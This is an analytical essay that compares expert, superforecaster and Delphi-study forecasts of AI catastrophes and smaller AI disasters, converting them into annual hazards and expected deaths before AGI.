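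LEAP's lower long-run forecasts are more likely to come from a difference in who answered than from experts becoming less worried. The tournament's AI experts were 30 volunteers, many of whom probably had an unusual interest in existential risk, while LEAP recruited hundreds of people from several professions. Tournament participants also debated in teams for months, whereas LEAP participants answer a monthly questionnaire. The results of the two surveys aren't enough to separate these effects from a real change of mind.

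A rough calculation also suggests that the groups differ in how dangerous they think powerful AI would be. In 2022 the AI experts gave a 9% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by then. Assuming all of that risk came from AGI, dividing 0.35% by 9% gives about a 4% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if AGI arrives by then. The same calculation gives 1% for the 2022 superforecasters, equal to the 2026 experts' forecast under rapid progress. That exact match is probably luck, since rapid progress and AGI aren't quite the same condition. The AI experts' 9% also comes from only five people.

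The comparison between the slow and rapid scenarios is more reliable than the one between 2022 and 2026, because one panel answered the same question for both scenarios. But some of the extra risk in the rapid scenario may come from weaker regulation rather than speed itself, since governments are more likely to have chosen not to restrain AI companies in a world where progress is rapid.

### Why speed matters to the panel

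Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt mandatory protections before anything could kill that many people.

This argument is reasonable if progress is slow, and the median expert did think a much smaller AI disaster was more likely than not by 2050. It is weaker if progress is rapid, because AI that goes from assisting people to surpassing the best of them within a few years may leave little time between the first warning and a far more capable system.

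The argument also requires governments to act on the warning. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't meet the survey's criterion, because Anthropic had already released both models, but it shows that a government can act against a particular model.

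The institute also compared each expert's forecast of an AI catastrophe with their forecast of a catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed 67% of the century's catastrophe risk to AI, and under slow progress about 30%. Experts who gave AI a smaller share thought other dangers posed a large risk of catastrophe even without AI.

The panel doesn't seem to expect rapid AI progress to make catastrophes from other causes, such as war and pandemics, much more or less likely. In the rapid world, the median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, which leaves about 5 percentage points for everything except AI. In the slow world, if AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5 points. These are rough estimates, because medians don't combine exactly in this way.

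Experts asked to imagine AI surpassing the best humans by 2030 still give only a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, perhaps partly because they expect the world to change much more slowly than the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's next survey, which covered economic growth under the same scenarios. With rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year recently, and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% growth or more. Even 10% would fall short of the tournament's 15% threshold for transformative AI. If AI still has so little effect on the economy twenty years after it surpasses people, it presumably controls less of what they need to survive.

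### AGI dates and changes of mind

LEAP's previous survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question on AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

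The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If this happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The dates don't account for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80% gives an overall chance of AGI of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between the last two puts the chance at 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the headline date.

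The superforecasters' overall chance by 2047 is also 40%, about twice what the tournament's superforecasters gave for 2050. The LEAP experts' 40% for 2050 is close to the 46% that five AI experts gave in 2022. The definitions differ, and in 2022 the judge was to be Nick Bostrom rather than a panel, but superforecasters seem to have moved much closer to the experts on timing.

LEAP has better evidence of changed minds from a question it had already put to its members in 2025. Members rate the impact AI will have had by 2040 on Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale", where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest for nine months. About 74% of participants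 stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

AI progressed faster than some of the forecasters' other predictions. When the survey opened, the best AI model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert 1.5 hours, by METR's measure. The median expert expected this task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos, so more than four-fifths of the expected growth had already happened. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028.

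### How likely is each scenario?

An overall forecast requires a probability for each scenario. LEAP's first survey instead asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The original version of the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, presented the answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves, with 23% for rapid progress by 2030 and 28% for slow progress.

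The difference is easier to see in symbols. If p is a person's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b the share they expect to choose it if it doesn't, then their best answer is

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 20% to choose "rapid" if it doesn't, should answer 36%. An answer of 23% from someone with the same expectations of the panel implies that they give rapid progress only a 4% chance, or 16% if they expect just 10% of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly. The answer equals the forecaster's probability only if they expect every panellist to judge correctly, or if the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

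Nobody knows how many respondents noticed. titotal points out that the question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and that one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted to misreading it. The 23% is therefore probably a mixture of probabilities and predicted votes that no calculation can separate.

The institute corrected the wording in its report and the launch post. Ezra Karger defended the idea behind the question, saying that even a stubborn expert who would call any future "rapid" can usefully predict what other experts will say, and that researchers can score the prediction. That is a good reason to include such a question, but as titotal replied, researchers can't tell from one answer whether a person doubts rapid progress or the panel. titotal suggested also asking directly for the probability of each scenario.

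In another Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14% and moderate progress 47%, which leaves 39% for slow progress. AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress together 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. Combining the economists' probabilities with the LEAP medians gives only a range, because the risk under moderate progress could be anywhere between the slow and rapid figures.

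| Overall chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the economists' probabilities | 0.21–0.64% | 1.6–3.4% | 3.1–6.9% |
| With LEAP's 23% and 28% treated as probabilities | 0.29–0.74% | 1.9–3.9% | 3.8–7.8% |

The wording error matters less here than the missing forecast for moderate progress. That gap alone makes the top of the economists' range for 2030 three times the bottom. The error would matter more if the true probability of rapid progress were very low. If it were 4%, for example, the bottom of the range for 2030 would be 0.12%. The probability may be fairly low, because experts who give AGI a 20% chance by 2039 can't give it much of a chance by 2030, and the rapid scenario also requires excellent robots.

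With the economists' probabilities, the range for 2030 includes the 2022 experts' forecast of 0.35%, but the ranges for 2050 and 2100 are well below their forecasts of 5% and 12%. The 2026 forecasts cover only the four and a half years to the end of 2030, so even 0.21% is about the same yearly risk as the 2022 forecast.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

One of LEAP's forecasts about AI progress has already been put to a hard test. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025, asking whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems at the time. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

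In November 2026 AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The median expert had given this kind of event a 60% chance by the end of 2040, which looks like a fairly good forecast, but the proof came surprisingly early. Assuming a constant yearly rate from the date of the survey, the forecast implied only about a 7% chance of success by November 2026, and anyone who expected AI to improve along the way should have given even less.

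The proof also makes the slow scenario look out of date. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to hard problems, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run labs in 2030. By late 2026, AI agents were also often completing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The slow scenario now seems unlikely for mental work, but robots could still arrive late, and the panel might choose "slow" in 2030 because of that.

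This evidence should shift some probability from slow to rapid progress. For a forecaster whose views match the panel's medians, shifting 10 percentage points would raise the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.09 percentage points for 2030, 0.4 for 2050 and 0.8 for 2100.

Some people would not draw that conclusion. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, both the concerned participants and the sceptics expected a success of this kind to barely change their estimates of the risk.

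## Forecasts of smaller AI disasters by the early 2030s

The tournament and LEAP define an AI catastrophe as one that kills at least 800 million people. LEAP's May and June 2026 survey also covered a far smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

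Experts and superforecasters also estimated when the event would happen if it does. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and a one-in-two chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying those shares by the totals for 2050 gives:

| Chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 15.5% | 31% | 62% |
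| Superforecasters | 17.5% | 35% | 70% |

The figures for 2031 and 2035 are approximate because they are products of medians. For example, if three forecasters give total probabilities of 30%, 62% and 90%, and put 25%, 10% and 50% of that chance before 2031, respectively, the median total (62%) times the median share (25%) is 15.5%. But their own forecasts for 2031 are 7.5%, 6.2% and 45%, with a median of 7.5%. The error is smaller if the people who think the event most likely also expect it soonest, which seems plausible.

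### A fairly steady yearly risk

If each date means the end of that year, the experts' figures convert to an annual hazard of 3.0% from mid-2026 to 2031, 4.9% from 2032 to 2035 and 3.9% from 2036 to 2050. The superforecasters' hazards are 3.4%, 5.8% and 5.0%. If the hazard were constant and the experts' total stayed at 62%, a quarter of that 62% would accumulate by autumn 2030 and half by late 2035. The experts' dates are therefore close to those they would have given if they expected the yearly risk to stay the same.

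In the 2022 catastrophe forecasts, by contrast, the AI experts' annual hazard rose about sixfold after 2030 and the superforecasters' rose 29-fold. The 2026 catastrophe forecasts suggest that the higher threshold for a catastrophe is not the main reason for this difference, even though AI can already cause small disasters and perhaps cannot yet cause enormous ones. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the LEAP experts' forecast of an AI catastrophe, with no scenario attached, as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

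| LEAP experts' average annual hazard | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031–2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| More than 10% of humanity | 0.067% | 0.086% |

The yearly risks of a catastrophe and of a smaller disaster both rise by about a third after 2030. Lowering the threshold makes the yearly risk about 45 times higher in each period but hardly changes how that risk grows over time. If 0.3% and 2% are rounded, the unrounded forecasts could imply anything from a one-quarter fall in the yearly catastrophe risk after 2030 to a doubling, but even a doubling would be far less than the sixfold rise in 2022.

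The death threshold may matter more if AI progress is slow. In that scenario, the experts' forecast hazard of a catastrophe rises about two and a half times after 2030. The institute does not forecast the smaller event separately for each scenario, but AI that is only a capable assistant could still contribute to 50 deaths.

### What the forecasters expect to go wrong

LEAP's forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Fewer forecasters named transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

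None of these causes requires AGI. Less capable software could also cut power to a hospital, for example. In 2022 the main argument for low early risk was that AGI would come late, but that argument has little force for a disaster of this size.

The deaths threshold is probably much easier to reach than the money threshold, since a single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median LEAP expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. So even a whole year of reported American losses would probably stay below $100 billion, and the LEAP question requires that much from a single event. A long power cut, however, could cost far more than the FBI's figures would show.

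This time the superforecasters are more worried than the experts, by eight percentage points. In 2022 the AI experts' median probabilities of catastrophe were 6 to 35 times the superforecasters'. The new difference is small and the participants are not the same, so little can be concluded from the order. Still, the result is some evidence that superforecasters don't give low probabilities to everything bad involving AI. They seem to expect AI accidents but doubt that one would grow to kill hundreds of millions of people.

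The public initially gave AI-caused human extinction by 2100 a 2% probability, about five times the tournament superforecasters' figure, yet the public in LEAP gave the 50-death event only half the probability that superforecasters did. Perhaps people without forecasting practice distinguish less between a disaster that kills dozens and one that kills everybody, though the 2% depended heavily on how the organisers asked the question.

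### The MIT and Queensland study

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises a larger set of near-term forecasts, collected by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts who started it completed every round.

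The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to late 2030, from toxic content to AI pursuing its own goals. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the global collapse of democracy.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity.

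| Risk, to late 2030 | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five were still above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

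According to MIT FutureTech, the researchers told experts who foresaw several kinds of harm to use the highest level that applied. An expert who expected $100 billion in losses and no deaths would therefore have counted that outcome as "catastrophic". Nobody gave a separate probability for a million deaths, so the study doesn't support the claim in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), which read the top figures as a 20% risk that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions".

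The researchers ranked the five risks by average severity across all five levels. Axios also wrongly describes them as the ones with higher probabilities of catastrophe. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones isn't in the top five, but its chance of catastrophic harm was about 17%, higher than for false information.

### Why the two surveys disagree

The LEAP experts gave a 15.5% chance that an AI-driven event will kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone, over a period that ends about a year earlier. They used the same $100 billion threshold, but their threshold for deaths was 1 million. If both surveys counted only deaths from single events, the Delphi figure should be much lower than the LEAP figure.

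This is largely because the Delphi study also counts harm that builds up over time. Its question covered harm from a given risk over five years and did not require a single event. Several experts took the catastrophic level to be $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years, and one wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than that. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well for most people.

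LEAP's cybercrime forecasts show how easily gradual losses could reach the Delphi level of $100 billion. Interpolating between the experts' medians gives about $170 billion in losses reported to the FBI from 2026 to 2030 if AI progress is slow, and about $240 billion if it is rapid. To reach the Delphi level, AI would have to cause roughly three-fifths of the slow total or two-fifths of the rapid one, and these totals include only the losses that Americans report. On this reading, a catastrophic result for weapons and cyberattacks could happen just because present trends continued, even if LEAP's harm event did not happen.

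The Delphi definition also includes intangible harm, so a surveillance state or a lasting authoritarian takeover could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. Including intangible harm probably matters most for power centralisation and least for weapons.

The two surveys also make different assumptions about policy. Delphi's business-as-usual scenario excludes new safety measures, whereas LEAP's forecasters gave probabilities for the world they expected, and the median expert saw an even chance that a major government would restrict an AI release by 2030. The fairest comparison would therefore use a Delphi figure somewhere between 12% and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. That range includes LEAP's 15.5%, but it covers only one of 24 risks.

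The 24 risks overlap, so their probabilities shouldn't be added together. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, the deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between developers is mostly a reason other things go wrong. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 24 risks overlapped completely, the chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The researchers didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn against inferring that it is high. However, even the lowest possible combined probability under business as usual is higher than LEAP's forecast for 2031.

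### Averages, boxes and specialists

The Delphi figures may also be higher because the study reports means, while LEAP reports medians. If seven of ten experts put catastrophic harm at 5% and the other three put it at 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is 21.5%. The Delphi study found that experts disagreed most sharply about how much probability to give the catastrophic level, so the mean and median for that level probably differ a lot. The 95% intervals don't show the size of this difference, only how much the mean might vary with a different sample of experts.

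Asking experts to divide points among five boxes, instead of giving one probability, may also have raised the estimates. Someone with no clear opinion may put points in every box, and an even split puts 20% on catastrophe. If a quarter of the experts split their points evenly, they would add 5 percentage points to the average for every risk. The lowest Delphi figures seem to reflect this. It's hard to believe that AI that performs less well for some groups of people has a 5% chance of causing a civilisation-scale disaster by 2030, even after governments and companies have acted to prevent it.

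The severity categories also had a gap. "Severe" financial loss ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" loss began at $100 billion, because the researchers had raised the catastrophic threshold after a trial run. One expert asked where to put a loss between the two. Anyone who counted such losses as catastrophic would have given a higher probability of catastrophe.

The Delphi experts were specialists in AI risk, and nearly all had worked on it for at least two years. Some had volunteered through a public form. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 120 people rated dangerous capabilities and 84 rated weapons and cyberattacks. People who choose to study a danger are likely to think it serious. LEAP's mix of economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers should have less of this bias.

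When all 272 Delphi experts could choose up to three risks that worried them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Dangerous capabilities were level with the loss of a shared sense of reality, which wasn't among the five most severe risks. This fits the suspicion that specialists gave higher severity ratings to risks in their own subjects, although people may also choose the risks they hear about most often.

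Recruiting specialists can't fully explain high forecasts, because a crowd of general forecasters has produced one too. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. The estimate appears on the page for a separate Metaculus question, *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs in some important way occur* (2023), which resolved no.

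The Metaculus event should be less likely than LEAP's, because it requires 20 times as many deaths or about twice the financial loss, and only a malfunction counts. Yet the Metaculus figure is more than twice the LEAP experts' 15.5% for the same deadline. The two groups can't both be right, but no such event has occurred to settle which is further off. Forecasts of AI disasters can evidently differ more between groups than between fairly close thresholds.

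### A million deaths on LEAP's figures

The Delphi researchers noted that the 2022 tournament's probabilities of AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, were much lower than theirs. They attributed this to the tournament's higher threshold of 800 million deaths. LEAP's forecasts can be used to test that explanation because the same panel forecast both a very small disaster and a very large one.

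Suppose the yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills at least x people falls as a power of x:

h(x) = h(50) × (x / 50)^(−a)

The LEAP experts' early hazards are 3.0% a year for 50 deaths and 0.067% a year for 800 million. Fitting the formula to those two points gives a ≈ 0.23, so each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the risk by about 40%. For a million deaths, the formula gives 0.3% a year, or about 1.5% over five years.

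This estimate is interpolated between two points and is probably too high. Some of the 3.0% is for events that reach $100 billion without killing 50 people. Ordinary accidents also become rare quickly as they get bigger, while engineered pandemics and wars could kill hundreds of millions at once, so the probability likely falls steeply at first as the death toll rises, then flattens. Under the LEAP figures, the five-year chance of an AI disaster killing a million people must be between 0.3%, the chance of a catastrophe, and 14%, the chance of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion.

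On the same curve, lowering the threshold from 800 million deaths to 1 million raises the probability less than fivefold. That would raise the 2022 experts' 0.35% to about 1.6%, still far below the Delphi study's 21.5%. The higher threshold explains part of the difference, but most of it must come from the other outcomes included in the Delphi study, its method of questioning, and its choice of respondents.

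Asking the same forecasters about several thresholds would be better than drawing a curve between two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) does something close to this with AI models, which research the questions and produce new forecasts every week. The models can cover many combinations of deadline and severity. They now approach superforecasters' accuracy on a standard forecasting test, but that test uses questions with known answers. A forecast about a disaster that kills a million people is as hard to check from a model as from a person.

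## Expected deaths before transformative AI

Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill gives its expected deaths, the average toll across all the futures a forecaster considers possible. With at least 800 million deaths in any AI catastrophe, the median forecasts for 2030 give:

| Forecast | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | Expected deaths, at least | Per year |
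|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 superforecasters | 0.01% | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| 2022 AI experts | 0.35% | 2.8 million | 350,000 |
| 2026 experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 640,000 | 140,000 |
| 2026 experts, rapid progress | 1% | 8 million | 1.8 million |

The yearly column averages the 2022 forecasts over eight years and the 2026 forecasts over four and a half. For comparison, road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Only the rapid-progress figure is higher, and the superforecasters' figure is less than 1% of the road toll.

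Road deaths hardly change from year to year, whereas an AI catastrophe would either kill at least 800 million people or not happen. The superforecasters' median probability of one by 2030 is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying that probability by 800 million deaths gives an expected toll of at least 80,000, but nobody expects the actual toll to be anywhere near that.

### Why these figures are floors

The table counts every catastrophe as killing a tenth of humanity, the minimum for a catastrophe. If the average catastrophe killed a quarter, every figure would be two and a half times as high.

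The 2022 extinction forecasts for 2030 (0.0001% from superforecasters and 0.02% from AI experts) allow a partial correction. Counting eight billion deaths for extinction and 800 million for any other catastrophe raises the superforecasters' total from 80,000 to about 87,000 and the experts' from 2.8 million to 4.2 million. The experts' extinction forecast is a seventeenth of their catastrophe forecast, but extinction counts for ten times as many deaths as any other catastrophe.

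The table also leaves out disasters that miss the definition. An AI-designed virus that killed 700 million people would add nothing to it.

The table's figures are minimums only if the forecast probabilities are right. If the true chance of a catastrophe is a tenth of the forecast, expected deaths could easily be lower than the figures shown. The figures also don't subtract any deaths that AI prevents. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so medical advances that cut that number by 1% would save more lives than a catastrophe would be expected to take under the slow-progress forecast.

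### Risk by 2030 and risk before AGI

A forecast for 2030 covers some catastrophes that would happen after transformative AI arrived, if it arrived early, and it leaves out everything that happens before transformative AI but after 2030. If C is a catastrophe by the deadline and T is the arrival of transformative AI by the deadline, then

P(C) = P(T) × P(C|T) + P(not T) × P(C|not T)

The first product is the risk from futures where transformative AI arrives in time, and the second is the risk from futures where it doesn't. The tournament's participants forecast P(C) but neither of the conditional probabilities.

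The superforecasters did not forecast transformative AI by 2030 either, so this section uses AGI as a proxy. Their median chance of AGI by 2030 was 1%, on the question with Nick Bostrom as judge. If AGI would bring a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030, it would account for their whole forecast of 0.01% (1% of 1%), leaving nothing for the 99% of futures without AGI. If it would bring only a 0.1% chance, it would account for a tenth of the forecast, and nearly all the expected deaths would come from futures without AGI.

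The AI experts gave AGI a 9% chance, so if the risk given AGI were 3.9%, AGI would account for their entire 0.35% estimate. The table shows how expected deaths in futures without AGI depend on that risk, which is unknown.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if AGI arrives by then | Superforecasters: expected deaths without AGI | AI experts: expected deaths without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80,000 | 2.8 million |
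| 0.5% | 40,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1% | 0 | 2.1 million |
| 2% | Impossible | 1.4 million |
| 3.9% | Impossible | 0 |

"Impossible" means that the risk from AGI alone would exceed the group's total risk. The experts' column relies on AGI forecasts from only five people. If AGI instead had the 3% probability given by experts of all kinds, the risk conditional on AGI would have to be almost 12% to account for the experts' total risk.

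One team wrote that a catastrophe on this scale would probably need AGI, which suggests that the row closest to what people believed is near the bottom of each column. The survey after the tournament suggests a higher row. In it, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Their catastrophe forecast for 2100 was 5.6 times their extinction forecast, so this might correspond to a 5.6% chance of catastrophe, or 0.13% a year over about 45 years with AGI. An AGI that arrived before the end of 2030 might have two years to do harm by the deadline, giving a conditional risk of about 0.26%. AGI would then explain only a quarter of the superforecasters' 0.01% forecast.

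If we apply the same steps to the AI experts' forecast, about a third of their 0.35% comes from AGI. Every step is a guess, and the assumption of an even spread is especially doubtful. If AGI is most dangerous just after it arrives, its share should be higher.

The decomposition also does not account for the order of events. If AI helped to cause a nuclear war in 2027 and AGI arrived in 2030 anyway, the deaths would fall under T, even though they came before AGI. This matters little for a 2030 deadline but more for a 2050 one.

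Using AGI in place of transformative AI makes a bigger difference. The superforecasters gave transformative AI, under the growth-based definition, only a 3.8% chance by 2070, so they must have thought it very unlikely by 2030. If they would have said 0.1%, even a 1% risk of catastrophe given transformative AI would account for only a tenth of their forecast. On this definition, almost all of the 80,000 expected deaths come before transformative AI. Some of these deaths could be caused by AGI before the economy has time to boom. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would probably also prevent the boom.

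### Expected deaths if progress is slow

The 2026 panel's slow-progress forecast of 640,000 expected deaths is the most direct estimate of the danger without transformative AI, because it doesn't require dividing up a total. But it provides little information about the period after 2030, and it applies only if progress is slow.

Moderate progress would probably not bring transformative AI by 2030, but it might be more dangerous than slow progress. When given no scenario, the panel's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, which implies at least 2.4 million expected deaths. Subtracting the contributions of slow and rapid progress from this total gives a rough estimate of the contribution from moderate progress.

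The economists gave rapid progress a probability of 14%, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. The rapid scenario therefore contributes 0.14 percentage points (14% of 1%) to the overall risk, and the slow one contributes 0.03. That leaves 0.13 points for moderate progress, which implies a risk of about 0.27% in that scenario. Slow and moderate progress together account for about 1.3 million of the 2.4 million expected deaths, a little over half.

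The estimate depends heavily on the weights given to each scenario. *Introducing LEAP* reports 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. These are predicted votes rather than probabilities, but if they were used as weights, the rapid scenario would contribute 0.23 points, and slow and moderate progress together would account for only about 560,000 expected deaths, less than a quarter of the total.

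Either way, some of the rapid scenario's deaths may also come before transformative AI, since a catastrophe in 2027 could involve much weaker systems.

### From 2030 to 2050

Most of the time before transformative AI may lie after 2030. An estimate for the longer period has to count each year's risk only in futures where AGI hasn't arrived yet. If h is the annual hazard in year t and A is the chance that AGI has arrived by then, the total is approximately

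Σ h(t) × (1 − A(t))

The hazards are the panel's slow-progress medians, 0.018% a year until the end of 2030 and 0.046% a year from 2031 to 2050. For A, the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI dates imply an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. We assume the chance rises linearly from zero in mid-2026 to 20% at the end of 2039, then linearly to 40% at the end of 2050.

| Period | Years | Average chance that AGI hasn't arrived | Annual hazard | Risk before AGI |
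|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 4.5 | 97% | 0.018% | 0.08% |
| 2031–2039 | 9 | 87% | 0.046% | 0.36% |
| 2040–2050 | 11 | 70% | 0.046% | 0.36% |
| Total | 24.5 | | | 0.79% |

Rounded to 0.8%, the total implies 6.4 million expected deaths at 800 million per catastrophe, ten times the slow-progress figure for 2030 alone.

The AGI dates have little effect on this result. Doubling the chance of AGI at every date, to 40% by 2039 and 80% by 2050, lowers the total only to 0.58%, or 4.7 million deaths. Even then, AGI mostly arrives late in the period, after many of the risky years have passed.

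The hazard matters more, and it is probably too high in one respect. The experts' 1% for 2050 under slow progress presumably includes futures in which AGI arrived in the late 2030s and then caused a catastrophe, but the sum counts all of that risk as coming from weaker AI. If the hazard before AGI stayed at its early rate of 0.018% a year until 2050, the total would be 0.35%, or 2.8 million expected deaths.

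The AGI dates bias the estimate in the same direction. They are dates by which most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it arrives, so the sum may count some years with AGI as years without it. AI has also advanced quickly since the panel gave its dates.

Other simplifications make the estimate too low. AI could be much more capable than the slow scenario allows and still fall short of AGI. Using the panel's forecasts that are not conditional on any scenario, with hazards of 0.067% and then 0.086% a year, doubles the total to 1.6%, or 13 million deaths. That figure is probably too high, because it includes risk from AGI. The world's population will also probably be above nine billion by 2050, so a tenth of it would be more than 900 million people. As before, the estimate assumes that every catastrophe kills as few people as the definition allows.

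A reasonable range is therefore about 3 to 13 million expected deaths before AGI, although the answer could be well outside it if the medians are wrong. If transformative AI is instead defined by economic growth, the panel's growth forecasts suggest that it may well not arrive by 2050, even with rapid progress. If it doesn't, all of the panel's 2% risk of catastrophe by 2050 comes before it, and the expected deaths are at least 16 million.

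### Means and medians

All these totals use medians, but expected deaths should be calculated from the mean. Someone who thinks each member of a group is equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean of the group's probabilities, and expected deaths are proportional to that probability.

When probabilities are very small, a single high answer can make the mean much larger than the median. If one of the 88 superforecasters answered 10% for 2030, that answer would add 0.11 percentage points to the group's mean, which is eleven times the median of 0.01%. It would add about 900,000 expected deaths to an estimate based on the mean, while the median implies a total of 80,000. The median would barely change if that person had answered 0.02% instead.

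The 2026 forecasts have the same problem. If 5% of the experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophe under slow progress and everyone else gave 0.08%, the median would still be 0.08%, but the mean would be 0.58%. Expected deaths by 2030 would be 4.6 million using the mean, compared with 640,000 using the median.

The real answers varied at least that much. For AI-caused extinction by 2030, the lowest superforecaster answer was exactly zero at every stage of the tournament, and the highest in the first stage was 21.9%. The median was 0.0001%. The organisers reported a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) of 2.6 percentage points.

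That is enough to put a minimum on the mean. A probability p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is never larger than p. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, equals the mean of p² minus the square of the mean, so

σ² ≤ m − m²

where σ is the standard deviation and m the mean. With σ at 0.026, m must be at least 0.068%. The superforecasters' mean forecast of extinction by 2030 was therefore at least 680 times their median. At eight billion deaths, it implies at least 5.4 million expected deaths from extinction alone, compared with 8,000 using the median.

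One or two people probably account for nearly all of this figure. If one of 88 forecasters answers 21.9% and the rest answer zero, the standard deviation is already 2.3 points and the mean is 0.25%, or 20 million expected deaths. The mean gives that one answer the same weight whether the forecaster believed humanity had a more than one-in-five chance of dying out within eight years, misread the units, or made a typing mistake.

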